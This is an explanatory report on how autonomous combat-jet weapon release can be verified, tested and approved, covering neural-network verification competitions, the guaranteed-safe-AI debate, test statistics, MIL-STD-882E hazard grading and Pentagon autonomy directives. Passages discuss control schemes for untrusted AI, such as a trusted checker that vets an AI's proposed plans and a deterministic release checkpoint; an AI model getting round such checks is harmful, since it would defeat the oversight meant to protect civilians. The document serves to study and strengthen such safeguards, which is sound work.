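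An annual competition measures the progress of tools that verify neural networks. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven entered in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Each ACAS Xu problem had a time limit of 116 seconds.

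The entries show what tools can attempt at each size.

| Networks | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety properties over the system's entire range of states |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
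| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Only 18 problems involved the largest network, and the winner left 209 unsolved overall, so its high total is weak evidence of how well it handles networks of that size. The properties also get narrower as the networks grow. For the smallest, a proof covers everything the modelled system can encounter, while for image classifiers it covers tiny changes to one picture.

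Training a network to be easier to verify helps but doesn't remove the problem. One network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, labelled 83.5 per cent of test pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent, a tool could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, less than 1 per cent of the brightness scale, would alter the label. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding network labelled 57.2 per cent correctly and was provably stable on 35.5 per cent.

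Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The worst gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug, and the winner gave one. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in about two months with an AI coding tool. The organisers want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

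For a weapon, deciding what to prove is a more basic obstacle than the software's size. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true of every bus and false of every missile launcher. Researchers therefore prove that the label stays the same under small changes to the picture, but the label can still be wrong. For example, a tool could prove that a detector labels a certain ambulance a missile launcher under every such change.

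One way around this is to model the scenes themselves. In another entry, one network generates pictures of a car ahead from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tool has to prove that the estimate is close to the true distance. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can produce, but a real camera also records fog, mud and vehicles that the generator cannot produce.

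### The guaranteed-safe-AI debate

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

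The argument needs a premise about each of the three parts, and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* disputes all three premises. Dickson also discusses an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that makes bolder claims, including some about drones.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model good enough if it covers the effects that matter to the specification. It need not be complete, and it may overstate dangers where it is uncertain.

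Dickson replies that proofs apply to symbols, and the physical world only roughly matches them. The software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 came with a proof that bugs in the code would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. Dickson adds that even a perfect model needs accurate data about the present state of the world, and getting that data is often the hardest part.

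In the comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro answers that physicists have a complete formal theory of everyday matter and that each branch of engineering has tested models built on it. Another commenter objects that engineers rarely derive those models from basic physics, and instead rely on measurements and overbuild to allow for effects they cannot model.

Physics can predict where a bomb will land, within a margin of error, but no theory can show where people are standing. If the model treated ground as occupied whenever that was uncertain, the guarantee that no weapon would hit people would hold, but the aircraft could hardly ever release one.

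A proof that software will not cause harm depends on a specification that captures the harm. A commenter on Dickson's essay accepts that engineers can prove how their own program behaves, such as that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that the program harms nothing elsewhere is a different task, because the specification would have to include every way the rest of the world can go wrong.

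A defender of Dalrymple and colleagues replies that Dickson attacks a broader claim than they make. The defender gives narrow examples, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI hardware that provably works only within a set area.

This reply is convincing for a release gate, whose rule mentions only a zone, a switch and a signal. It does not work for the rule "never harm a civilian", because whether someone is a civilian depends partly on what that person does, and a civilian and a combatant can look identical to every sensor on the aircraft.

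Large neural networks are hard to verify. Omohundro proposes designing systems so that people can verify them, instead of trying to verify existing ones. An untrusted AI could submit each plan with a proof that the plan meets the rules, and a small trusted program would check the proof before the plan was carried out. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests extracting the algorithm that a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code and proving the code correct. The example in the talk is a network that adds numbers, which Tegmark calls a toy example. Nobody knows whether a network that recognises vehicles contains an algorithm compact enough to extract.

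Dickson expected AI to help with the proofs but much less with models and specifications, and so far this looks right. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and Claude's 180 million lines fit that forecast. But Tolmach and Klaus now find that the bottleneck is in models and specifications, as Dickson did.

Dickson's final objection is that even with a flawless proof, someone has to show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no manufacturing defects. Dickson concludes that this would require intensive, continuous physical inspection. Companies that provide AI services, which Dickson also discusses, might refuse such inspection. The objection carries less weight for an air force, which already inspects its aircraft, although ground crews can miss a crossed wire.

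The two camps also disagree about policy. Tegmark would ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans drugs that lack them. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours using AI to write verified software but does not consider this a substitute for other work on AI safety. Dickson thinks formal methods will make drones safer but does not expect a proof that drones can never cause harm.

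### Where proof fits

The claims about a release gate run from ones that engineers can prove to ones that no proof can reach.

| Claim | Can engineers prove it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's design opens only when armed, in a permitted zone and with fresh consent | Yes, in a few steps | The inputs are correct |
| The gate's machine code does the same | Yes, with more work | The processor works as its makers describe |
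| The mission software cannot alter the gate | Yes, on a kernel like seL4 | The access policy is right and the hardware works |
| The zone input is "yes" only where nobody could be hit | Only the calculation | Sensors, wind estimates and population maps |
| The weapon leaves only when the gate is open | No | Wiring, connectors and the rack |
| No civilian will ever be harmed | No | All of the above, the target's identity and what people do |

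The third column is useful in itself because writing a proof forces people to state their assumptions. Klein and colleagues note that this lets engineers concentrate their reviews and tests on the parts that no proof covers. For the gate, those parts are mostly the map, the position data and the few metres of wire between the relay and the rack.

The proof also applies only to the version of the gate that engineers verified, so they should keep the gate small and change it rarely. Updating the mission software doesn't invalidate the proof, but if a new version requests releases in more places, the gate is more likely to rely on a part of its map that is wrong.

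## How much testing can show

Testing has to cover whatever has not been proved about a system. But a run of tests without a failure only puts an upper limit on how often the system fails, and showing that failures are rare takes a very large number of tests.

### Three divided by n

Suppose a team runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

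(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the failure rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20. The same rule applies to hours of operation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 500 jets flying an hour a day each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 16 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 16,000 years |

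Even these figures are optimistic, because 500 jets running the same software on similar routes partly repeat one another's tests.

Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers running 10,000 copies of it at once would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an observer who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a one in two chance of running for another 1,000.

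Fixing bugs as they appear does not remove the limit on what testing can show, because the frequent bugs show up early and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as testers removed bugs, and extrapolated the trend. To reach the target, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a real command and control system, where almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

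### Evidence from before the tests

Later work takes into account what engineers usually know about a system before they test it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how this knowledge changes the amount of testing driverless cars need. The aim was to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about one every 92 million miles. Tests alone would require 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million, while one who was only 10 per cent sure would need 476 million.

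Reaching 95 per cent confidence means reaching odds of 19 to 1. The confident assessor starts at 9 to 1, so the test miles must roughly double the odds, while the doubtful one starts at 1 to 9, so the miles must multiply them by 171. The method is deliberately pessimistic in assuming that a car which misses its safety goal is only just worse than the claimed limit, which is the hardest case for a test to expose.

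Assessors can draw stronger conclusions from testing if they start with confidence that the software contains no dangerous faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this explains how airliner certification works. If assessors are 99 per cent confident of this, the software has at least a 99 per cent chance of completing any number of flights without a dangerous failure. After 1,000 such flights, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is at most about one in 400, however often a faulty version would fail. An observer who knew only about the first 1,000 flights would put that chance at one in two.

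The conclusion then depends on whether the 99 per cent is justified. It might be for a small release gate with a proof, but nobody has a comparable basis for mission software with learned components. A developer's good record is a poor substitute. Under a formula that Littlewood and Strigini give, if a company's last eight products all met their target, that record justifies only 90 per cent confidence that the ninth will.

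Some engineers reject such figures altogether. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, mention practitioners they respect who consider probabilities for design faults a dangerous temptation to self-delusion. Ashmore (2014), writing from the UK's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. How much testers can show depends on the system, and a gate of a few hundred lines of code is a far better candidate than a program that plans a patrol.

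### Forty-three flights

General Atomics has logged 9.3 million flight hours on its standard autopilot. If there had been no failures in that time, which the company has not claimed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one per 3 million hours. The new autopilot, whose weight miscalculation brought down the YFQ-42A, had flown only about 43 times.

One loss in 43 flights is a rate of 2.3 per cent. The upper bound is the loss rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one loss falls to 5 per cent:

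(1 − p)⁴³ + 43 × p × (1 − p)⁴² = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.11

The same method gives a lower bound of about 0.1 per cent, so the record is consistent with a loss rate anywhere from about one in 800 flights to one in nine.

This is a rough calculation. The company's president told Trimble "like 43 flights" at the Berlin air show, after flying had resumed, so the count may include flights with both the faulty and the repaired software. The formula also assumes that every flight carries the same risk, but a wrong weight causes trouble only with some fuel loads and manoeuvres. If ten of the 43 flights came after the repair and none crashed, they would support only an upper bound of 26 per cent on the repaired version's risk of crashing per flight.

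Losing an aircraft is also a different event from releasing a weapon, and a flight with empty racks gives no direct evidence about whether a rack will hold. By the end of November 2026, one intended missile shot had been announced for each American type. After one success, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95 per cent. The YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), so that shot did not test a live warhead. To show that a jet's weapons go astray less often than Russia's glide bombs, which do so in roughly two of every 1,000 launches, an air force would need about 1,500 launches with no strays.

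### When the software changes

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the same version of the software. Changing one line of code can introduce a failure that earlier tests could not have revealed. Littlewood and Strigini write that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards without failure. An air force that counted only test hours from the current version and updated its 500 jets every month would never collect more than 15,000 hours on one version, enough to rule out a failure rate of one per 5,000 hours or higher.

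Discarding all the evidence from the old version seems wasteful when an update is small. Zhao and colleagues (2020) therefore calculated how many new miles a car needs after an update if the old version drove 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs none. One who is 99 per cent sure needs 19 million, and one who is 80 per cent sure needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor had strong prior confidence in the old version but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

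*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) finds that old evidence also has limited value. It models a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 traffic situations. Before seeing any driving record, the assessor is 80 per cent sure for each season that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With 200 failure-free summer situations and no winter record, confidence in the claim is at least 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises that minimum to only 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. Further winter situations soon add almost nothing, because they cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

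These results come from a worked example, not from real cars, and the software in it stays the same. The researchers count software updates as a change of context but leave them to future work. The example also favours reusing evidence, because it moves to summer roads, which are usually easier. A combat jet moves to a harder setting, from a closed desert range to crowded airspace, and few assessors could be 90 per cent sure that the new setting is no worse.

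### Getting more out of each test

Simulation is the obvious way to run large numbers of tests. By 2020 the driverless-car company Waymo had driven 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If one computer can simulate a release decision in a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers can simulate 3 billion decisions in three and a half days. Those tests would support an upper bound of one wrong release per billion decisions, but only for the simulated system.

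Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that doubt then remains about the simulator and the program that marks each result as right or wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance that the simulator leaves out a condition that makes the real system fail once in 1,000 decisions. That adds an average risk of one in 100,000 per decision, and further runs do not reduce it. The marking program can also be wrong. If it reads the same stored approval as the release gate, it will mark a shot as right even when that approval is out of date. The US Department of Defense guide says that simulations and test tools must be verified, validated and accredited if they support decisions about buying a system.

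Testers can also search for failures by steering the simulator towards difficult cases instead of sampling ordinary flights. This often finds faults faster, but it doesn't give a failure rate by itself. For example, a search might find that a gate wrongly opens one time in ten when the radio link drops just after an approval. If the link drops this way in one decision in 10,000, the fault adds a risk of one in 100,000 per decision. If an enemy is blocking the link and it drops this way in one decision in 100, the added risk is one in 1,000. To calculate a rate, testers need to know how often each condition will occur in service, and in a war those frequencies are largely guesswork.

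A long list of fixed bugs can mislead, because fixing faults that rarely cause failures hardly makes a system safer. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites an old finding that over 60 per cent of the faults in some large IBM systems each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini put the share at about a third. The 2025 paper concludes that neither searching for faults nor sampling ordinary driving is always better. A weapons release programme needs both kinds of testing.

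In fault injection, engineers cause rare faults deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. They cut the power, freeze a sensor or corrupt a message, and check whether the other barriers keep the weapon on the rack. If a certain fault occurs once in 10,000 flight hours and the barriers hold in all of 3,000 injections, they fail at most about once in 1,000 such faults. The combined rate is then at most about one release per 10 million flight hours, which would take about 30 million hours to show by flying. The calculation covers only the faults that engineers thought to inject, and it relies on an estimated fault rate. The results also depend on how the weapon is set up for the test. On the Forrestal, a power surge would have been harmless in a test with the safety pin in place, but the pin was out when a surge fired a rocket in 1967.

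In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the real release computer, wiring and rack to a simulated flight, with a meter in place of the rocket motor. These tests can reveal a stray pulse during a restart that a software simulation may miss, but they can't run faster than real time. Ten test rigs running day and night for a year give 87,600 hours. If no failures occur in that time, engineers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per 29,000 hours.

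Butler and Finelli describe an exception. If a system acts rarely and testers can run each action quickly, they can skip the time between actions. A jet might face one release decision an hour, while a rig could run one every ten seconds. The ten rigs would then get through 31 million flight hours' worth of decisions in a year. This can reveal errors in the decision itself, but not faults from stray current, which can arrive at any moment, or from a counter that overflows after 40 hours of continuous running. Butler and Finelli also warn that somebody has to check whether each answer is right, which may take longer than producing it.

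Flights with inert weapons test conditions that a rig can't reproduce, such as vibration, cold and the airflow around a falling bomb. The inert weapons have to match the live weapon in weight, shape and wiring, or the results won't apply to it. The small number of flights limits what these tests can show. If inert bombs stay on their racks through 300 flights, the upper bound on the chance of an unwanted drop is 1 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating the 1998 bomb-rack limit of one event in 10,000 missions at the same confidence would take 30,000 missions without an event.

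### Flying with the release circuit disconnected

The recorded dry run is the method with the most potential. Ground crew disconnect the release circuit, the jet flies an ordinary training mission, and a recorder stores every command that would have fired a weapon. A fleet of 500 jets, each flying once a day, would collect 100,000 such flights in 200 days. If none contained a wrong command, the upper bound on the error rate would be three wrong commands per 100,000 flights.

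Testers still have to judge whether each release command was correct. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a similar problem with a monitor that can brake a driverless car. Once it brakes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so assessors have to reconstruct it from the data. Disconnecting the release circuit avoids much of this problem, because the missile stays on the jet, the target flies on, and investigators can later find out whether the target was an airliner.

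The recorder has to keep enough detail to distinguish between types of error. In Salako and Muhammad's illustration, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. For a release monitor, a needless intervention means a lost shot, and a failure to intervene could mean a missile over a town. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not distinguish between them. Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use it cautiously. A useful log would also include the software version, the inputs and the conditions at the time.

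A dry run is useful only if the software behaves the same with the circuit disconnected. If the stores management system reports an empty rack, the mission software may never reach the point of firing, and a clean record would then be no evidence of safety. The recorder should therefore also count correct firing commands, to confirm that the software got that far. Operators may approve shots more casually when they know that no weapon will be released. Peacetime flights also involve few hostile aircraft and little interference, and a dry run tests nothing beyond the point where the crew broke the circuit.

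### A test programme in order

A sensible programme starts with the cheapest and safest tests, and moves on only when the next stage can reveal something the earlier ones could not. The U.S. Air Force went from inert carriage through simulated commands to a missile shot. A fuller programme for a release system might look like this:

| Stage | What the team does | What stops the programme |
|---|---|---|
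| 1. Claim | Fixes the software version, the failure rate to show and the definition of a wrong release | The team cannot agree on what counts as wrong |
| 2. Simulation | Runs random and difficult cases, with some known faults planted in copies of the software | The gate opens once against its rule, or the marking program misses a planted fault |
| 3. Test rig | Injects faults into the real computer, wiring and rack | Firing voltage appears without a valid command, however briefly |
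| 4. Dry runs | Flies with the circuit disconnected and records every firing command | A command that nobody authorised, or behaviour that the simulator cannot reproduce |
| 5. Inert carriage | Carries inert weapons over an empty range with the circuit connected | A rack unlocks or a weapon drops without a command |
| 6. Inert release | Releases inert weapons over the same range | A weapon hangs, leaves at the wrong time or lands outside its predicted footprint |
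| 7. Live release | Repeats the releases with live weapons | A fuze arms before safe separation, or any result from stage 6 |
| 8. Limited service | Flies armed with a few jets, away from people | Any unwanted release, or more blocked commands than the claim assumed |

Before the first test, the team should write down which results would stop the programme, because after a failure someone can always argue that it was bad luck. If the team accepts one failure and leaves the software alone, ruling out a rate of one per million hours takes about 4.7 million test hours instead of 3 million. If it repairs the software, the count of test hours for the repaired part goes back to zero. A release without a command should stop the programme every time, since the team cannot know whether it was bad luck until it has found the cause.

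What the team changed determines how far back in testing it has to go. A new gate program has to go through simulation again, and new wiring has to go back on the test rig. New mission software has to go through the simulations and dry runs again, where its errors would appear, but it can skip the inert drops if the gate, the racks and the jet's handling are unchanged.

Limited service can then expand in the way Rushby and colleagues describe for airliners, which may have only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Those flights can't justify a claim about a fleet's whole life, but they may justify flying a few aircraft for six months, and six months without a failure may justify a larger fleet for the next six. For armed jets, the air force could also expand the area, from open sea to thinly populated land, while still recording dry runs on every training flight.

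## Rules, safety reviews and the acceptance of risk

Every safeguard leaves some risk, so before a jet flies armed, an official has to decide that this residual risk is low enough to accept. In the United States, the official's rank depends on how bad the accident could be and how likely it is.

### Grading a hazard

American programmes grade hazards under MIL-STD-882E, the military standard for system safety, which has four categories of severity. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or leave them totally disabled. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one could make someone miss at least a day's work, and a negligible one less than a day. The categories also cover damage to property and the environment.

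Analysts then estimate how likely the accident is, here over the life of one aircraft, and read off the risk:

| Probability over one aircraft's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
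| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The number ranges are examples. A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that a design change has removed altogether.

Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, and a High risk goes to the service's acquisition executive, its most senior buyer. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users also has to agree, but the process includes no representative of the people who live under the flight path.

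### A release over a town

If a jet accidentally releases a live bomb over a town, the bomb could kill someone, so the hazard is categorized as catastrophic. A safe fuze doesn't change the category, because a falling 1,000-pound bomb can kill without exploding.

Suppose analysts put the chance at one in a million per flight, and the jet will make 4,000 flights in its life. The table shows how the grade changes as the programme adds protection.

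| Protection | Chance over one jet's life | Risk | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original design | 4 in 1,000 | High | Acquisition executive |
| Routes that avoid towns on 99 flights in 100 | 4 in 100,000 | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| The same routes, and an independent barrier that stops 99 in 100 of the remaining releases | 4 in 10 million | Medium | Programme manager |

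The hazard can't drop below Medium unless the programme eliminates it, for instance by never loading live weapons on flights that pass over towns.

Grading the risk over the life of one aircraft makes it look small. With the original design, a fleet of 500 jets would have about two accidental releases over towns in its lifetime. The standard has separate wording for the probability across a fleet, so an official should ask whether the analysts graded a single aircraft or the fleet. The "remote" level is also so wide that a jet with a one in 2,000 chance of such an accident gets the same grade as one with a one in 900,000 chance.

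A more awkward problem is that flight testing cannot demonstrate such low risks. The best-protected design in the table needs a rate of one release over a town in 10 billion flights, which would take 30 billion trouble-free flights to demonstrate. The official who accepts the risk therefore has to rely on an argument about the design. Lower claimed risks are harder to test, yet less senior officials approve them. The approving official is also responsible for delivering the jet on time, which is a good reason to have outsiders check the numbers.

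### Software that acts without a person

For software, MIL-STD-882E does not rely on an estimated failure probability. It combines the severity of the accident with the amount of control the software has, and the result sets how much analysis and testing engineers must do. For a catastrophic hazard, the main levels are:

| Control the software has | Index | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing else could catch its error in time | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
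| Semi-autonomous: independent mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | The same |
| Redundant: something else must complete the command, and independent backups cover each hazard | 2 | The same, without the analysis of code |
| Influential: it only supplies information for a decision | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing |

Classifying a jet as semi-autonomous therefore does not reduce its builders' work here. If they skip any of the work required at index 1, the programme must either finish it or ask for a High risk to be accepted.

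These rules work well for hand-written code, but reading the code of a learned component reveals little about how it will behave. In its 2021 safety guide for unmanned systems, the US Department of Defense says that adding AI does not reduce the rigour required. It predicts that existing techniques will probably become insufficient for autonomous functions, and that any shortfall could leave engineers unable to certify the software. It offers ways to reduce the risk in the meantime, but acknowledges that these do not fully prevent accidents.

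### The 2021 guide

The guide contains 36 short principles: nine for managers, 12 for operators and 15 for designers. They are guidance, and nearly all use the word "should". A programme that departs from one should document its reasons, and the official who accepts the risk should approve any added risk. Some of the standards the guide draws on, including those for munitions and release equipment, are mandatory.

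In its guide, the US Department of Defense says crews should load and energise weapons as late as possible. Designers should include at least two independent safety features, each able to stop a launch whether or not anyone commanded it. The department greatly prefers built-in features to procedures, which failed on the Forrestal because the crew was in a hurry. It also says designers need backups for failures that a person on board would have prevented.

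The guide is strictest about AI, which it does not allow to control bomb racks or the circuits that ignite rocket motors. It defines AI broadly enough to include software that plans or recognises patterns, which would cover much of a CCA's mission autonomy. But it also allows authorised software to consent to a shot within criteria set by an operator. These rules are compatible if the complex software only proposes shots and a simple program that can't learn approves or rejects them.

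That simple program would be a deterministic checkpoint that compares each plan with fixed limits before authorising it or passing it to the operator. The guide recommends limiting how long a function may run, where it may act and which of the vehicle's movements it may influence. For a patrol, the limits might be 20 minutes, one block of airspace and no descent below 3,000 metres. The checkpoint would reject a shot planned for the 21st minute. It would allow a shot at a light aircraft in the tenth minute, because none of these limits covers the type of target.

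The guide also warns against assuming that a part proven safe in one system will be safe in another. Its example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself 40 seconds into its flight in 1996. Software reused from Ariane 4 was still running, though it served no purpose after lift-off. It tried to store a number too large for the space in memory and sent the main computer an error code, which the computer treated as flight data.

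The main text and the glossary define "safe state" differently, which could cause trouble in a safety review. In the main text, it is a state with an acceptable level of risk, so an armed jet attacking a target can be in a safe state. In the glossary, it is a state in which the system can harm nobody, which no armed jet over a town could satisfy. A programme should write down which definition it uses.

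### Weapon safety boards

Each service has boards that examine weapons independently of the programmes that build them. The US Navy created its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after the Forrestal fire. The Air Force has a Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board, and the Army has the fuze safety board whose guidance is to assume that software will fail. For programmes shared by several services, the US Department of Defense guide names a Joint Weapon Safety Review Board.

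A developer sends the board test results and hazard analyses, such as fault trees and bent pin analysis. The board checks them against the design standards, including the numerical limits for fuzes, and can ask for changes or more tests. Its findings inform the official who decides whether to accept the risk.

The boards are best placed to catch an uncommanded release because they have decades of experience with racks, fuzes and rocket igniters. The guide's standards for such reviews also cover airworthiness and software safety, but none covers telling a hostile drone from a light aircraft. A weapon could pass every hardware test and still depend on an identification system that no board is well equipped to judge.

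### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it and who also co-authored the automation bias experiments, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

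The directive aims to minimise "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. That definition clearly covers a missile fired at a light aircraft that software mistook for a drone. It applies less clearly to a bomb that drops off a faulty rack, since nobody used force against anything. The directive also excludes unguided munitions, so it does not cover an ordinary bomb, however it is released.

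Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, but the directive sets no figure. The Pentagon's research chief is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so any figure would have to come from that office.

The directive requires testers to use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator again. Changes made after the first round of operational testing must be tested to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. This rule addresses the danger of software updates, but it does not specify how many hours of test flying an update needs.

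Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Before fielding, they must confirm that tests were realistic, that people can understand and switch off the system's functions, and that someone is monitoring its environment for changes.

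Whether a CCA needs this review depends on how pilots use it. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A jet is semi-autonomous, and exempt from the review, if the pilot selects each target or a specific group of targets and the jet has no mode intended for greater autonomy. A particular formation of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. A jet permitted to attack any hostile drone in a block of airspace would therefore normally count as autonomous.

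A supervised autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if it defends a crewed aircraft, or a deployed uncrewed one, against certain attacks and fires only at objects such as drones and missiles. A CCA wingman protecting a fighter from a drone swarm might qualify for this exemption, even over a city.

The boundary is also hard to apply in the air. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether a person still selected those targets.

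Just Security also points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous only because armed forces choose to use them that way. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission, but the operator makes the final decision to attack. A change of orders or software could remove that step. The U.S. Department of Defense directive forbids commanders to make such a change without approval, so the safeguard depends on people following the directive rather than on a technical limit in the weapon.

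The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the testing requirements, in cases of urgent military need. This limit is sensible because urgency changes how much risk is worth taking, but testing is still needed to determine how large the risk is.

### The revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticizes earlier bureaucracy for slowing the adoption of AI and calls for an end to unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, controllable and rigorously tested. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which most tests of learned software do not attempt to show.

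A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent the Pentagon six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon had told those countries about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether enemies might deliberately provoke an accident. An ally that lost civilians to an American drone might close its bases or airspace, so an enemy would gain more from the accident than from destroying the drone.

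The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has said little about how it applies even the current version. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether any CCA has been through the senior review.

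In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also require weapons to record how they selected their targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. The repository would be particularly useful because near misses are far more common than accidents, and there is no public count of near misses involving autonomous weapons. The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the weapons, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

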